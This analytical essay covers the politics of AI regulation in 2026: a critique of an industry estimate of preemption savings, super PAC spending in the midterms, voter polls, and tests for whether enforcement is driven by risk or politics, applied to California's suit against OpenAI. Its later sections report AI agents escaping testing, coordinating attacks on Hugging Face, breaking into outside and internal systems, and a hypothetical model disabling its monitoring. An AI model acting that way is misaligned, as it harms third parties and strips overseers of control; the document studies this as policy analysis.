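The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that overriding these laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), he attributes $561 billion of this to higher tax revenue and $39 billion to cheaper government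 contracts.

To estimate the tax revenue, Wagener started with a forecast from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He phased in that gain over ten years, until it reached $659 billion a year, and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of it.

Wagener attributes the entire gain from AI to preemption by comparing GDP "with federal preemption" to the Congressional Budget Office's ordinary forecast. His result is right only if AI adds the full 1.5% when Congress overrides state laws and nothing beyond the ordinary forecast when it doesn't. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not the effect of state laws on AI.

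Wagener's other calculation, for government contracts, suggests a more reasonable figure. It assumes that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20%. If they also increased AI's contribution to GDP by 20%, preemption would account for one-sixth of the $561 billion, or about $94 billion.

The $39 billion also looks too high. Wagener multiplies a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by the 20% rise in adoption, which gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. This calculation is right only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If 40% already use it, a 20% rise adds only 8% of the workforce, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. The corrected total is about $110 billion. Wagener gives no evidence for the 20% rise, and a 5% rise would reduce the total to about $31 billion.

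The estimate had also more than doubled in six months. In May 2025, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion. In that paper, Wagener assumed that AI would add a constant $120 billion a year to GDP, but in November he assumed the gain would grow every year. The increase came mainly from this change in method, so it is not evidence that state laws had become more expensive.

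Even a sound version of this estimate would be little help in judging frontier safety laws. It covers every state law on AI (legislatures passed 131 in 2025), and most of them have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It also leaves out any harm the laws prevent. The general complaint about conflicting rules is more reasonable. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do so.

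### Support begins to return

Attitudes in Washington began to change before the summer's incidents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The FTC still took its vote on state laws a month later, so the administration had become more worried about AI but had not given up its campaign against state regulation.

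After the attack on Hugging Face in July, developers also began asking for binding rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August and called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that the industry agree on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

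Self-interest was probably part of the motive, and OpenAI's leaders also sent mixed signals. Its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to a campaign network that wanted light rules and an end to separate state laws. Donations are useful evidence because they cost more than statements.

### What the campaign money bought

AI executives and investors financed two rival networks of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The spending and election figures in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

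| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

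Other totals are lower. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million from federal records up to 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want more, including smaller groups outside the two networks. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. The totals probably differ because they cover different groups, races and dates. In both Gage's and NDTV Profit's counts, the side that wanted more regulation spent more. This is unusual under the capture theory, which predicts that organised money will oppose costly rules.

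*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its money could not go toward elections, so its $40 million should have paid for other work. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, which helps explain why its success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%. Gage reports that the group lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan. Public First's Democrats mostly won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence that either side's money changed many votes.

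The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost by 35% to 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

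The victory also came with setbacks for the network. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he later backed state AI regulation.

### What voters said

Public concern was already high before the summer. *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that in a March NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. By Election Day, about two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The two polls used somewhat different questions and surveyed different groups, so the apparent rise of about ten points only suggests that concern grew.

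People can also be concerned about AI without voting on it. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. In the November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their House vote. This was the lowest share for any of the five issues in the poll, compared with 90% for corruption and 89% for the cost of living, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

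The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and many voters were thinking about the data centres. The industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on them. But in a survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28% gave environmental reasons for their concern about data centres, and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may have no opinion on how a developer should test a model.

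In a survey reported by CNBC, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. But voters can say they want a pause without considering what they would give up.

The data-centre campaign also shows how a politician can adopt a strict policy without enforcing it. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted the state to be the centre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that the state had to shut down its automatic system. Abbott lost his seat to a Democrat who had said the pause was "in name only".

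### After the elections

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Several members have promised to investigate AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond when AI systems malfunction.

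Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Keith reported that none of the three speakers at a December panel on the subject, including Fiefia and Schruers, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

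State enforcement could change sooner. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The winners could use general consumer-protection law against AI developers, as California and Alabama have done, without waiting for Congress or a new state law.

### Rising revenue and rising support

On the simplest view of political influence, rules should get weaker as an industry grows. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026, yet governments made decisions in both directions that year:

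| 2026 | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February | White House opposes Utah's HB 286, which then dies | Weaker |
| May | Colorado replaces its AI Act | Weaker |
| After 7 May | Connecticut's governor signs a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto | Stricter |
| July | EU postponement of high-risk duties takes effect | Weaker |
| July | Illinois adopts yearly audits for large frontier developers | Stricter |
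| November | Trahan proposes letting stricter state laws survive | Stricter |

Revenue was rising throughout, so it can't explain why some rules became weaker and others stricter. Who pays to comply may explain more. The rules that Colorado and the EU softened applied to thousands of ordinary businesses, such as banks and employers, whereas Illinois's law affects only a few very rich developers. This doesn't fit well with Stigler's theory, under which a small group with a lot at stake should be the most effective opponent. Utah's bill would also have affected only a few developers, but the White House opposed it. These six prominent cases are too few to establish a pattern.

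Peltzman's theory fits the recovery better because it predicts that officials will side with the public more when an industry is doing well. But evidence of danger was growing along with revenue, so a government responding only to risk could have made the same choices. The July attack can't have started the recovery, since Roll Call had already listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws in early June. The announcement of Mythos in April might have helped start it.

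The industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive gave money to the network that wanted stronger rules, while OpenAI's president and some of its investors financed the rival network. The industry's total revenue is therefore a poor measure of its influence on any particular bill.

The AI industry's commercial importance may have more effect on how much a safety law costs developers than on whether it passes. California passed a frontier safety law on its second attempt, with much smaller fines than SB 1047, the first attempt, would have allowed. New York kept its RAISE Act but cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% before the law took effect. Both would count as victories for regulation in a tally of new laws, but neither fine would be large enough to make a developer delay a valuable model.

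## How to tell risk-driven from politically driven enforcement

Developers' revenue and the evidence of danger both grew in 2026, so in hindsight an observer can attribute almost any enforcement decision that year to either one. This is much harder if the observer wrote down what each explanation predicts before the decision was made.

### Predictions to write down first

The predictions should cover which firms the regulator will target, when and how severely it will act, and what reasons it will give.

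| | Risk-driven enforcement | Politically driven enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Developers whose models could do the most preventable harm | Developers that officials gain by attacking, while others escape |
| Timing | Soon after new evidence about a risk | Around elections, budget votes or press campaigns |
| Severity | Rises with the harm and falls when the developer fixes the problem | Differs between firms that did the same thing |
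| Reasons | Specific, written before the decision and applied to other firms too | Vague, written afterwards or used only once |

Politics can make enforcement weaker or stronger, so an observer who suspects political influence also has to predict which. Otherwise the observer could explain leniency toward a large employer as protecting jobs and harshness as populism, and no enforcement record would be evidence against the theory. "The regulator will drop its case against the state's largest AI employer before the November election" is a useful prediction because it could turn out to be wrong.

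Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, similarly ask anyone who alleges capture to first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. For AI, the text of the safety law is a natural starting point for that account, but it rarely specifies which violations a regulator should pursue when it has too few staff to pursue them all.

### A model of the decision

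Whether a regulator acts on a suspected breach depends on at least five things, which a simple formula can combine into a score:

score = a × risk + b × cost + c × political weight + d × staff + e × legal certainty

The higher the score, the more likely the regulator is to act. Risk is the expected harm that acting would prevent, and cost is the compliance cost. Political weight is how much officials care about the firm for reasons unrelated to risk, for instance because it employs many people in a marginal constituency. Legal certainty is how likely a court is to uphold the decision. The letters are coefficients, and a factor with a coefficient of zero makes no difference.

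| Factor | Coefficient if risk drives enforcement | Coefficient if politics drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Positive | Smaller, perhaps zero |
| Compliance cost | Negative | Negative |
| Political weight | Zero | Negative for firms that officials want to protect, positive for firms they gain by attacking |
| Staff | Positive | Positive |
| Legal certainty | Positive | Positive |

The two explanations differ only on whether risk or political weight drives enforcement. An observer still has to account for staff and legal certainty, because both can vary with political weight. For example, large developers can afford better lawyers, so a regulator with no political motive may expect to lose more cases against them and bring fewer.

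Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, estimated a formula of this kind from the EPA's decisions between 1975 and 1989 on whether to ban cancer-causing pesticides, crop by crop. The EPA was more likely to ban a use that was riskier for the workers who applied the pesticide. Each extra $1 million that growers stood to lose in the first year made a ban about one percentage point less likely. Bans were also more common when environmental groups had commented on the EPA's proposal, and less common when growers had.

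Cropper and colleagues also found that environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and that growers commented more often when they had more to lose. The effect of the comments may therefore partly reflect risks or costs missing from the other figures, rather than political influence alone.

Political influence can also be invisible in the data. No environmental group commented on any of these decisions while Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee reputed to be unsympathetic to environmentalists, ran the EPA. The groups may have stayed silent because they expected her to ignore them.

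AI regulators have made far too few decisions for anyone to estimate five coefficients. Even with 242 decisions, Cropper and colleagues could do little to test the influence of different presidential administrations, because the decisions covered only 19 pesticides. For AI, the formula is more useful as a list of what to hold constant when comparing cases.

### Why leniency about cost proves little

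A regulator that serves the public also weighs the cost of compliance, so the main mistake to avoid is treating leniency toward a developer that faces high costs as evidence of politics. Suppose such a regulator requires a safety test whenever the expected harm it would prevent exceeds its cost. If a test would prevent $300 million of expected harm, the regulator requires it when it would cost the developer $100 million but not when it would cost $500 million. A regulator that cared only about developers' profits would also be more lenient about the $500 million test.

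Whether officials may weigh cost depends on the law. Cropper and colleagues note that American pesticide law requires officials to consider cost, while courts have read the Clean Air Act as forbidding the EPA to do so when it sets air-quality standards. Leniency because of cost would be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second, but in neither case would it show that officials had political motives.

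Better evidence comes from whether enforcement depends on who bears the cost. Suppose a test would cost either of two developers $100 million, and the expected harm is $300 million in both cases. If the regulator requires the test from a foreign company but excuses one based in the minister's constituency, the amount of the cost can't explain the difference. A change in treatment after an election, a budget vote or a lobbying campaign is informative for the same reason, provided the risk hasn't changed.

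Holding risk constant is difficult even where researchers have plenty of data. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied 130 hazardous-waste sites in Superfund, the American government's cleanup programme, and found that regulators' target risk levels largely followed political variables and common errors in judging risk. Politics makes enforcement stronger in this case. According to the Independent Institute, a free-market research group, areas with higher voter turnout or strong environmental groups get more of the EPA's attention, and other taxpayers pay most of the bill.

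A critique in *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the same two researchers' book measures benefits mainly by cancer cases. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, the main concern is often lead, which damages the nervous system. An expensive cleanup that prevents few cancers could look politically driven when officials were responding to another danger. Similarly, an AI study that measured risk only by a model's skill at cyberattacks could mistake a regulator's concern about biological weapons for a political motive.

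Regulators may also care who bears the risk. Cropper and colleagues calculated that the EPA's decisions implied a value of about $35 million for preventing one cancer case among workers who applied pesticides, but only $60,000 for preventing one among consumers, probably because each worker faced a much larger risk and the workers were easier to identify. Many people would consider that fair, so two cases with the same expected number of deaths don't always call for the same response.

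### How an honest regulator can look captured

A regulator can treat large companies better even if it gives no company special favours. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a mathematical model of an agency that approves products, using the US Food and Drug Administration as its example. The agency wants to protect its reputation for keeping consumers safe, which it can't repair after approving a dangerous drug, so it studies each drug until more information is no longer worth the delay.

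The agency's uncertainty about how dangerous a drug is, after a review of length t, is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is its uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how much chance affects the test results. Uncertainty falls as the review goes on, so an agency that starts with less of it needs less time.

Part of the agency's starting uncertainty is about the company, and that part shrinks as the agency reviews more of the company's products. Suppose uncertainty about the drug adds 1 to s, uncertainty about an unknown company adds another 1, σ² is 6 with time in months, and the agency approves the drug once S falls to 0.5. (In Carpenter's full model, the decision also depends on how dangerous the drug appears.) The review takes nine months for a newcomer, whose s is 2, and six months for a company the agency knows thoroughly, whose s is 1. The newcomer waits three months longer even if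 both companies are equally safe and have no political influence.

Large companies submit more products, so they gain the most from familiarity. In Carpenter's model, a familiar company with a somewhat poor safety record can get faster approval than an unknown company whose product has identical test results. Delays also hurt small companies more, because they have less money to cover their expenses while they wait.

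Carpenter finds another advantage for the first drug that treats a disease. In his model, patients press for approval only while they have no treatment. If the first drug cures 60% of them, an equally good second drug can help only 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the original group, so the agency gains less by approving it quickly. Politics affects the agency here, but the pressure comes from patients, and no company has captured the agency.

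The model needs some changes to fit AI enforcement, since an AI regulator usually decides whether to investigate an AI model that is already in use. But an AI regulator should also need to ask fewer formal questions of a developer it knows well. The European Commission left some developers out of its August requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. That could be an honest regulator's reason, but a captured regulator might give it too.

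If large companies have an advantage because the regulator is familiar with them, Carpenter expects that advantage to shrink or disappear among companies with the same number of past submissions. For AI, the most useful comparison would be between a rich company releasing its first frontier model and a small developer that the regulator has known for years. The regulator should treat the small developer more gently if familiarity explains the advantage, and the rich company more gently if political influence does.

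This comparison can also hide capture. If officials adopt a developer's point of view through years of contact, comparing only developers with equal contact would remove the effect the observer is looking for. The observer should therefore also check whether the officials have learned anything from this contact. If they have, they should be good at predicting which safeguards will fail at the developers they know best.

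### The same conduct by different firms

Suppose two developers release similarly capable models without the risk assessments they promised, and the regulator sues only one. If the other developer has more political influence and poses at least as much risk, that is some evidence that the decision was politically driven.

A regulator that sues only one of two developers may have innocent reasons. It may have staff for only one lawsuit. The other developer's promise may be vaguer, which would make that case weaker. Officials may also have sued over the clearer breach first to win a precedent they can use against the other developer.

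Most of these explanations can be tested against what the regulator does next. A regulator that wanted a precedent should pursue the other developer soon after winning, and one that was short of staff should act once it has hired more. If the regulator wins its case, doubles its staff and still does not pursue the other developer, the only innocent explanation left is the weakness of the law, which an independent lawyer can assess.

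The observer's sympathies can affect this test. An article in ProMarket lists a lack of unbiased auditors among the obstacles to measuring capture. One remedy is to remove the companies' names from the case files and have outside experts rank the breaches by seriousness before they learn which ones the regulator pursued.

### The same firm under different regulators

When one developer's model causes an incident in several places, the European Commission and two state attorneys general may all investigate it. Because the firm and the facts are the same, any difference in treatment must come from the regulators or their laws. The banking study also compared how different regulators treated the same firm, but those regulators followed a fixed rotation, whereas AI regulators choose their own cases.

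Regulators also differ in their powers, so an observer should compare their findings before their actions. If two regulators both conclude that a safeguard failed and only one imposes a penalty, the other may lack the power to do so. A lack of power is a much less likely explanation if they reach opposite conclusions from the same documents.

Staff shortages are an innocent explanation here too, as they partly were in *Inconsistent Regulators*. A regulator might also wait for another's results to avoid duplicating work, or start with informal talks where its law offers them. Waiting would be a more convincing explanation if the regulator had asked for the other's file and set a date for its own decision.

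If one regulator accepted a developer's safeguards and another rejected them, a later repeat of the same failure would be evidence against the one that accepted them, but it wouldn't show whether that regulator had been biased or just wrong.

### Timing around elections, budgets and share offerings

If a developer plans to sell shares to the public in October and the regulator postpones a decision about its model from September to November, the regulator may want to protect the offering. But the prospectus might also contain facts that officials need to study, or the developer might have offered to settle so that it can tell investors the matter is closed.

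Elections and budgets can affect the timing of enforcement even when officials have no political motive. Some officials avoid announcements just before an election so that they don't influence voters. An office may close many old cases at the end of a budget year, or stop opening new ones because it has run out of money. A deadline it gave the developer months earlier, as a step toward a fine, may also happen to fall before the vote.

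Enforcement decisions often fall close to political or financial events by coincidence, so the observer has to choose the dates to check in advance. The 30 days before each of three events, such as an election, a budget vote and a share offering, add up to 90 days, or about a quarter of the year. If a regulator makes five decisions at random times, the chance that at least one of them falls within those 90 days is about 76%.

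A change in enforcement that later reverses is more informative. If a regulator stops acting against large employers two months before an election and starts again a month after it, while its treatment of other firms doesn't change, staffing and new evidence are unlikely explanations. The lack of such a pattern is only weak evidence that politics played no part, since even the leniency in battleground states was no greater in election years.

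### New evidence in both directions

A risk-driven regulator should become stricter when new evidence shows that a model is more dangerous than people thought, and more lenient when it shows the model is safer. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a model can switch off its own monitoring, and the regulator demands a fix. A year later, better tests show the fix is unnecessary. A risk-driven regulator should drop the demand or explain why it still matters. A regulator that wants to please a frightened public may keep the demand anyway, and one that wants to please developers may accept evidence of safety more readily than evidence of danger.

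Cases where evidence of danger and press coverage appear separately help show whether a regulator is responding to risk or to politics. If an obscure technical report shows a serious danger and the regulator acts, it is probably following the evidence. A wave of inspections after a popular film about a rogue AI that contains no new facts is probably a response to public attention. Large accidents are poor tests because they produce evidence and press coverage at the same time.

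Officials can also misjudge evidence without any political motive. Viscusi and Hamilton found signs that regulators stuck too closely to initial estimates and gave too much weight to dangers that came easily to mind. They also found that regulators did not distinguish between risks to people living near a site and risks to people who might live there in the future. An AI regulator could likewise give the same weight to a danger in a model that millions use and a danger in a model that its developer may never release.

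A slow response has other innocent explanations. The regulator may lack people who can check a technical claim, or the law may not cover the new danger. The regulator may also have started with a private warning and planned a formal order only if the developer ignored it. In that case, there should be a dated letter to the developer that sets a deadline.

### Cases that the regulator dropped

Public enforcement records mostly cover cases that the regulator pursued, but political favours are more likely to be found among cases it dropped or settled for very little. An observer should follow every suspected breach from the first report to its final outcome, because leniency may appear only at the last stage, as it did in the EPA's penalties for politically connected companies.

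For AI, this means comparing the reasons for closing cases against different developers. "Insufficient evidence" is a good reason if investigators asked for the developer's logs and found nothing, but not if a senior official told them not to ask. The most informative cases are those in which staff recommended action and a senior official refused, especially if that official met the developer in between.

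Even then, the official may have known something the staff did not, such as a recent court ruling that weakened the case. A regulator may also drop a case because it needs the investigators for a more dangerous model, or because the developer has fixed the problem. Officials who escalate deliberately may suspend a case while the developer carries out its promises. Each of these reasons leaves evidence, such as a legal memo, a transfer of staff or a later check of the safeguard. A reason officials wrote down before the decision is more credible than one they gave after a journalist asked.

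### What it takes to show capture

These tests can reveal political influence, but proving capture also requires showing that the industry deliberately caused the change. An industry can benefit from a decision by coincidence or by mistake, so the benefit alone doesn't prove capture.

A document that seems to reveal regulatory capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation, because the industry could use the regulator. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected to happen. An email in which an AI executive boasted of having a regulator under control would have the same weakness.

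They also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if the regulation did not exist, and weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They expect weak capture to be much more common. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to fix the regulator, but not to abolish the law.

### A worked example of updating

Suppose a regulator closes a case against a large developer, and an observer thinks politics and risk are equally likely to be the reason, so the odds of politics versus risk are 1 to 1. Each new piece of evidence multiplies these odds by how likely the evidence would be if politics had driven the decision, divided by how likely it would be if risk had.

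| Evidence | Likelihood if politics drove the decision | Likelihood if risk drove it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator closed the case just before a vote on its budget | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| A newspaper reports that the developer's lobbyists met the head of the agency that month | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The regulator publishes its own test, which shows that the safeguard works | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |

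Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 2 × 1/3 = 2. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of politics, which is a probability of 67%.

Two more newspapers then repeat the story about the meeting. If the observer multiplies by 2 for each of them, the odds rise to 8 to 1 and the probability to 89%. But if both newspapers relied on the original report, they add no information, so the observer should use a ratio of 1 for each.

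The budget vote and the meeting may also overlap as evidence. If developers' lobbyists visit the agency before every budget vote, a meeting was likely regardless of why the agency closed the case. Once the observer knows that a vote was near, the likelihood of a meeting might be 66% if politics drove the decision and 60% if risk did. The meeting's likelihood ratio then falls from 2 to 1.1, and the probability of politics falls to 52%, almost where it began. It helps to consider how surprising each new fact would be to someone who already knew the others.

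The result also depends on the starting probability. An observer who first gave politics a 20% chance would end at 33% with the ratios in the table. The calculation leaves out other explanations, such as a staff shortage, and including one would lower the probabilities of both politics and risk.

### What ten cases can't show

Suppose a regulator acted in 1 of 5 cases against politically connected developers and in 3 of 5 cases against others. With so few cases, chance could easily produce the gap between 20% and 60%.

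Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how easily chance could produce a split this uneven. The regulator acted in four of ten cases, and there are 210 ways to choose four cases out of ten. Exactly one action falls on the connected developers in 50 of them, as it did here. Three actions fall on them in another 50, none in 5, and all four in 5. So 110 of the 210 arrangements are at least as uneven as the real one, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.52, well above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use.

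With five cases in each group, only a split at least as extreme as 0 against 4, or 1 against 5, would meet that standard. If the regulator's true rates were 20% and 60%, such a split would occur only about 14% of the time. A heavily biased regulator could therefore usually pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that a regulator is unbiased.

The same rates would give a p-value of about 0.06 with 15 cases in each group and 0.02 with 20. AI regulators may not have 40 comparable cases for many years. The test also assumes that the cases are independent, and five cases from one incident provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than five.

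### Records to request

An observer should ask the regulator for:

- a log of every suspected breach, with the date the regulator learned of it, the source and the outcome;
- the staff's recommendation in each case, the final decision and the name of whoever changed it;
- the written rules for setting priorities, including earlier versions;
- the risk assessments and test results that officials had at the time of the decision;
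- the estimates of compliance cost, and who supplied them;
- the calculation of each penalty, from the starting amount to the final one;
- calendars and letters that show contact with developers, ministers and legislators;
- staff numbers, vacancies and hours spent on each case;
- a summary of the legal advice, if the full text is confidential;
- warnings and deadlines that the regulator sent to developers in private;
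- the later jobs of officials who worked on the case.

Records of contact between AI developers and regulators need to show what each developer asked for and when. Pesticide manufacturers commented on nearly every EPA decision, so Cropper and colleagues could learn nothing from whether a manufacturer had commented. Large AI developers probably talk to their regulators all the time too, so an observer would learn little from knowing only that they had talked.

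The records also have to exist. The EPA did not have to publish information about its meetings with interested parties until 1985, ten years into the period that Cropper and colleagues studied. They could therefore analyse its final decisions but not the earlier proposal stage, when much of the lobbying may have taken place. AI regulators are only now opening their first cases, so legislators can still require them to keep these records from the start.

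Regulators will refuse some requests for records in order to protect trade secrets or open investigations. The observer can then ask for the dates of the records and the job titles of the people involved, without the contents. If the list includes a staff recommendation on 3 March, a meeting with the developer on 10 March and a reversal on 12 March, an auditor or a legislative committee would know which documents to demand, although the sequence would not prove political influence.

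## The tests applied to three enforcement decisions

In 2026, California sued OpenAI but none of its competitors. The European Commission questioned developers for four months without fining any. No penalty action under SB 53 became public after the first allegations early in the year. Either risk or politics could explain each decision.

### California's choice of OpenAI

If Attorney General Rob Bonta based his decision on risk, OpenAI should have had more serious incidents than its competitors or done less to prevent them. He would probably also act against any developer with a comparable record once he has the evidence and the staff. If he wanted to protect the industry for political reasons, he would probably have spared the companies that bring the state the most money. If he wanted to attack it for political gain, he would probably have picked a famous company at a moment that helped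 him, even if its competitors had behaved as badly.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all found that their models got into other organisations' systems, but the public knows much more about OpenAI's incidents than about the others':

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known number | More than 80 losses of control | Four cases of unauthorised access | Three companies hacked | Not public |
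| Source of the number | OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office | Company's own disclosure | Company's own disclosure | None |
| Largest known incident | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days | Access to outside systems during testing | Access to three companies' systems | Access to outside systems during testing |
| Known subpoena from California | Yes | No | No | No |

OpenAI's 80 cases and Anthropic's four are a poor basis for comparing the two companies. OpenAI gave its figure to a regulator that was investigating it, while the other companies chose what to announce, and the figures count different things. Nobody outside the companies knows how much testing each one did. Even if the figures counted the same thing, the two companies would have the same rate of incidents if OpenAI had run twenty times as many agents as Anthropic.

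The difference in severity is clearer. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that a swarm of them gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No publicly known incident involving the other three developers is on this scale. However, outside investigators and state lawyers have examined OpenAI's incidents, and an equally close look at its competitors might find more.

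OpenAI's monitoring also counts against it. NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, but the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint. A regulator concerned only with risk could reasonably doubt that six days were enough to fix the problem.

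The companies' cooperation can't be compared, because a company that never received a subpoena had no chance to refuse to answer one. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its incidents, which OpenAI disputes. The alleged refusal may explain why Bonta sued instead of asking more questions, but not why he questioned OpenAI first.

### The state's money and Bonta's election

California's financial interest in AI predicts leniency toward both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't explain the suit against OpenAI. It also doesn't explain why Bonta treated the two companies differently, unless he cared much more about Anthropic's share of the money than OpenAI's.

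The fight over state AI laws is a better political explanation for the difference. OpenAI's president helped finance the campaign network that wanted federal law to override these laws, while Anthropic funded the other side. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office, so he had a political reason to prefer Anthropic. But Google and Meta belong to a trade association that also lobbies against separate state laws, and he didn't sue them either. Their incidents may have been too minor to support a case. If so, the lack of lawsuits against them is weak evidence about his motives.

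Bonta also had a reason to look tough on OpenAI in particular. He had approved its corporate restructuring in 2025, and in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Suing the company after the Hugging Face attack could have helped him answer those critics. But he is not known to have reopened the deal when they wrote to him, and he announced his investigation only after the attack, which suggests the coalition's pressure wasn't enough to make him act.

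Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, 13 days after voters re-elected him, so it can't have won him votes in that election. He also had little need of them. He had led the June primary by 57% to 38%, according to CBS News' *California attorney general race pits Rob Bonta against Michael Gates*. That article lists gun violence, consumer protection and reproductive rights among his campaign themes but doesn't mention AI. Early counts in the general election had him ahead by about 64% to 36%, according to IBTimes UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race After 100th Lawsuit* (2026).

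An official might also delay a suit until after an election to avoid angering a rich industry. That is unlikely here, because Bonta publicised the investigation in September and the subpoena on 1 October, when AI donors still had time to spend money against him. Neither the subpoena nor the suit falls within the 30-day pre-election window used in the earlier timing test, but the subpoena misses it by only four days, so a 45-day window would have included it. The ordinary explanation for the suit's November date is that Bonta's office served the subpoena on 30 September, found the answers inadequate and took a few weeks to prepare a case.

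Bonta may have been thinking about a later election. California limits attorneys general to two terms, and he has now won two. He had twice considered running for governor before deciding in January 2026 to stay in his post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Atty. Gen. Rob Bonta opts against running for governor. Again* (2026). A well-known lawsuit could help him win another office whenever he filed it, so the filing date can't confirm or rule out this motive. He had also filed 100 lawsuits against the Trump administration by mid-October, so one more prominent case needs no special explanation.

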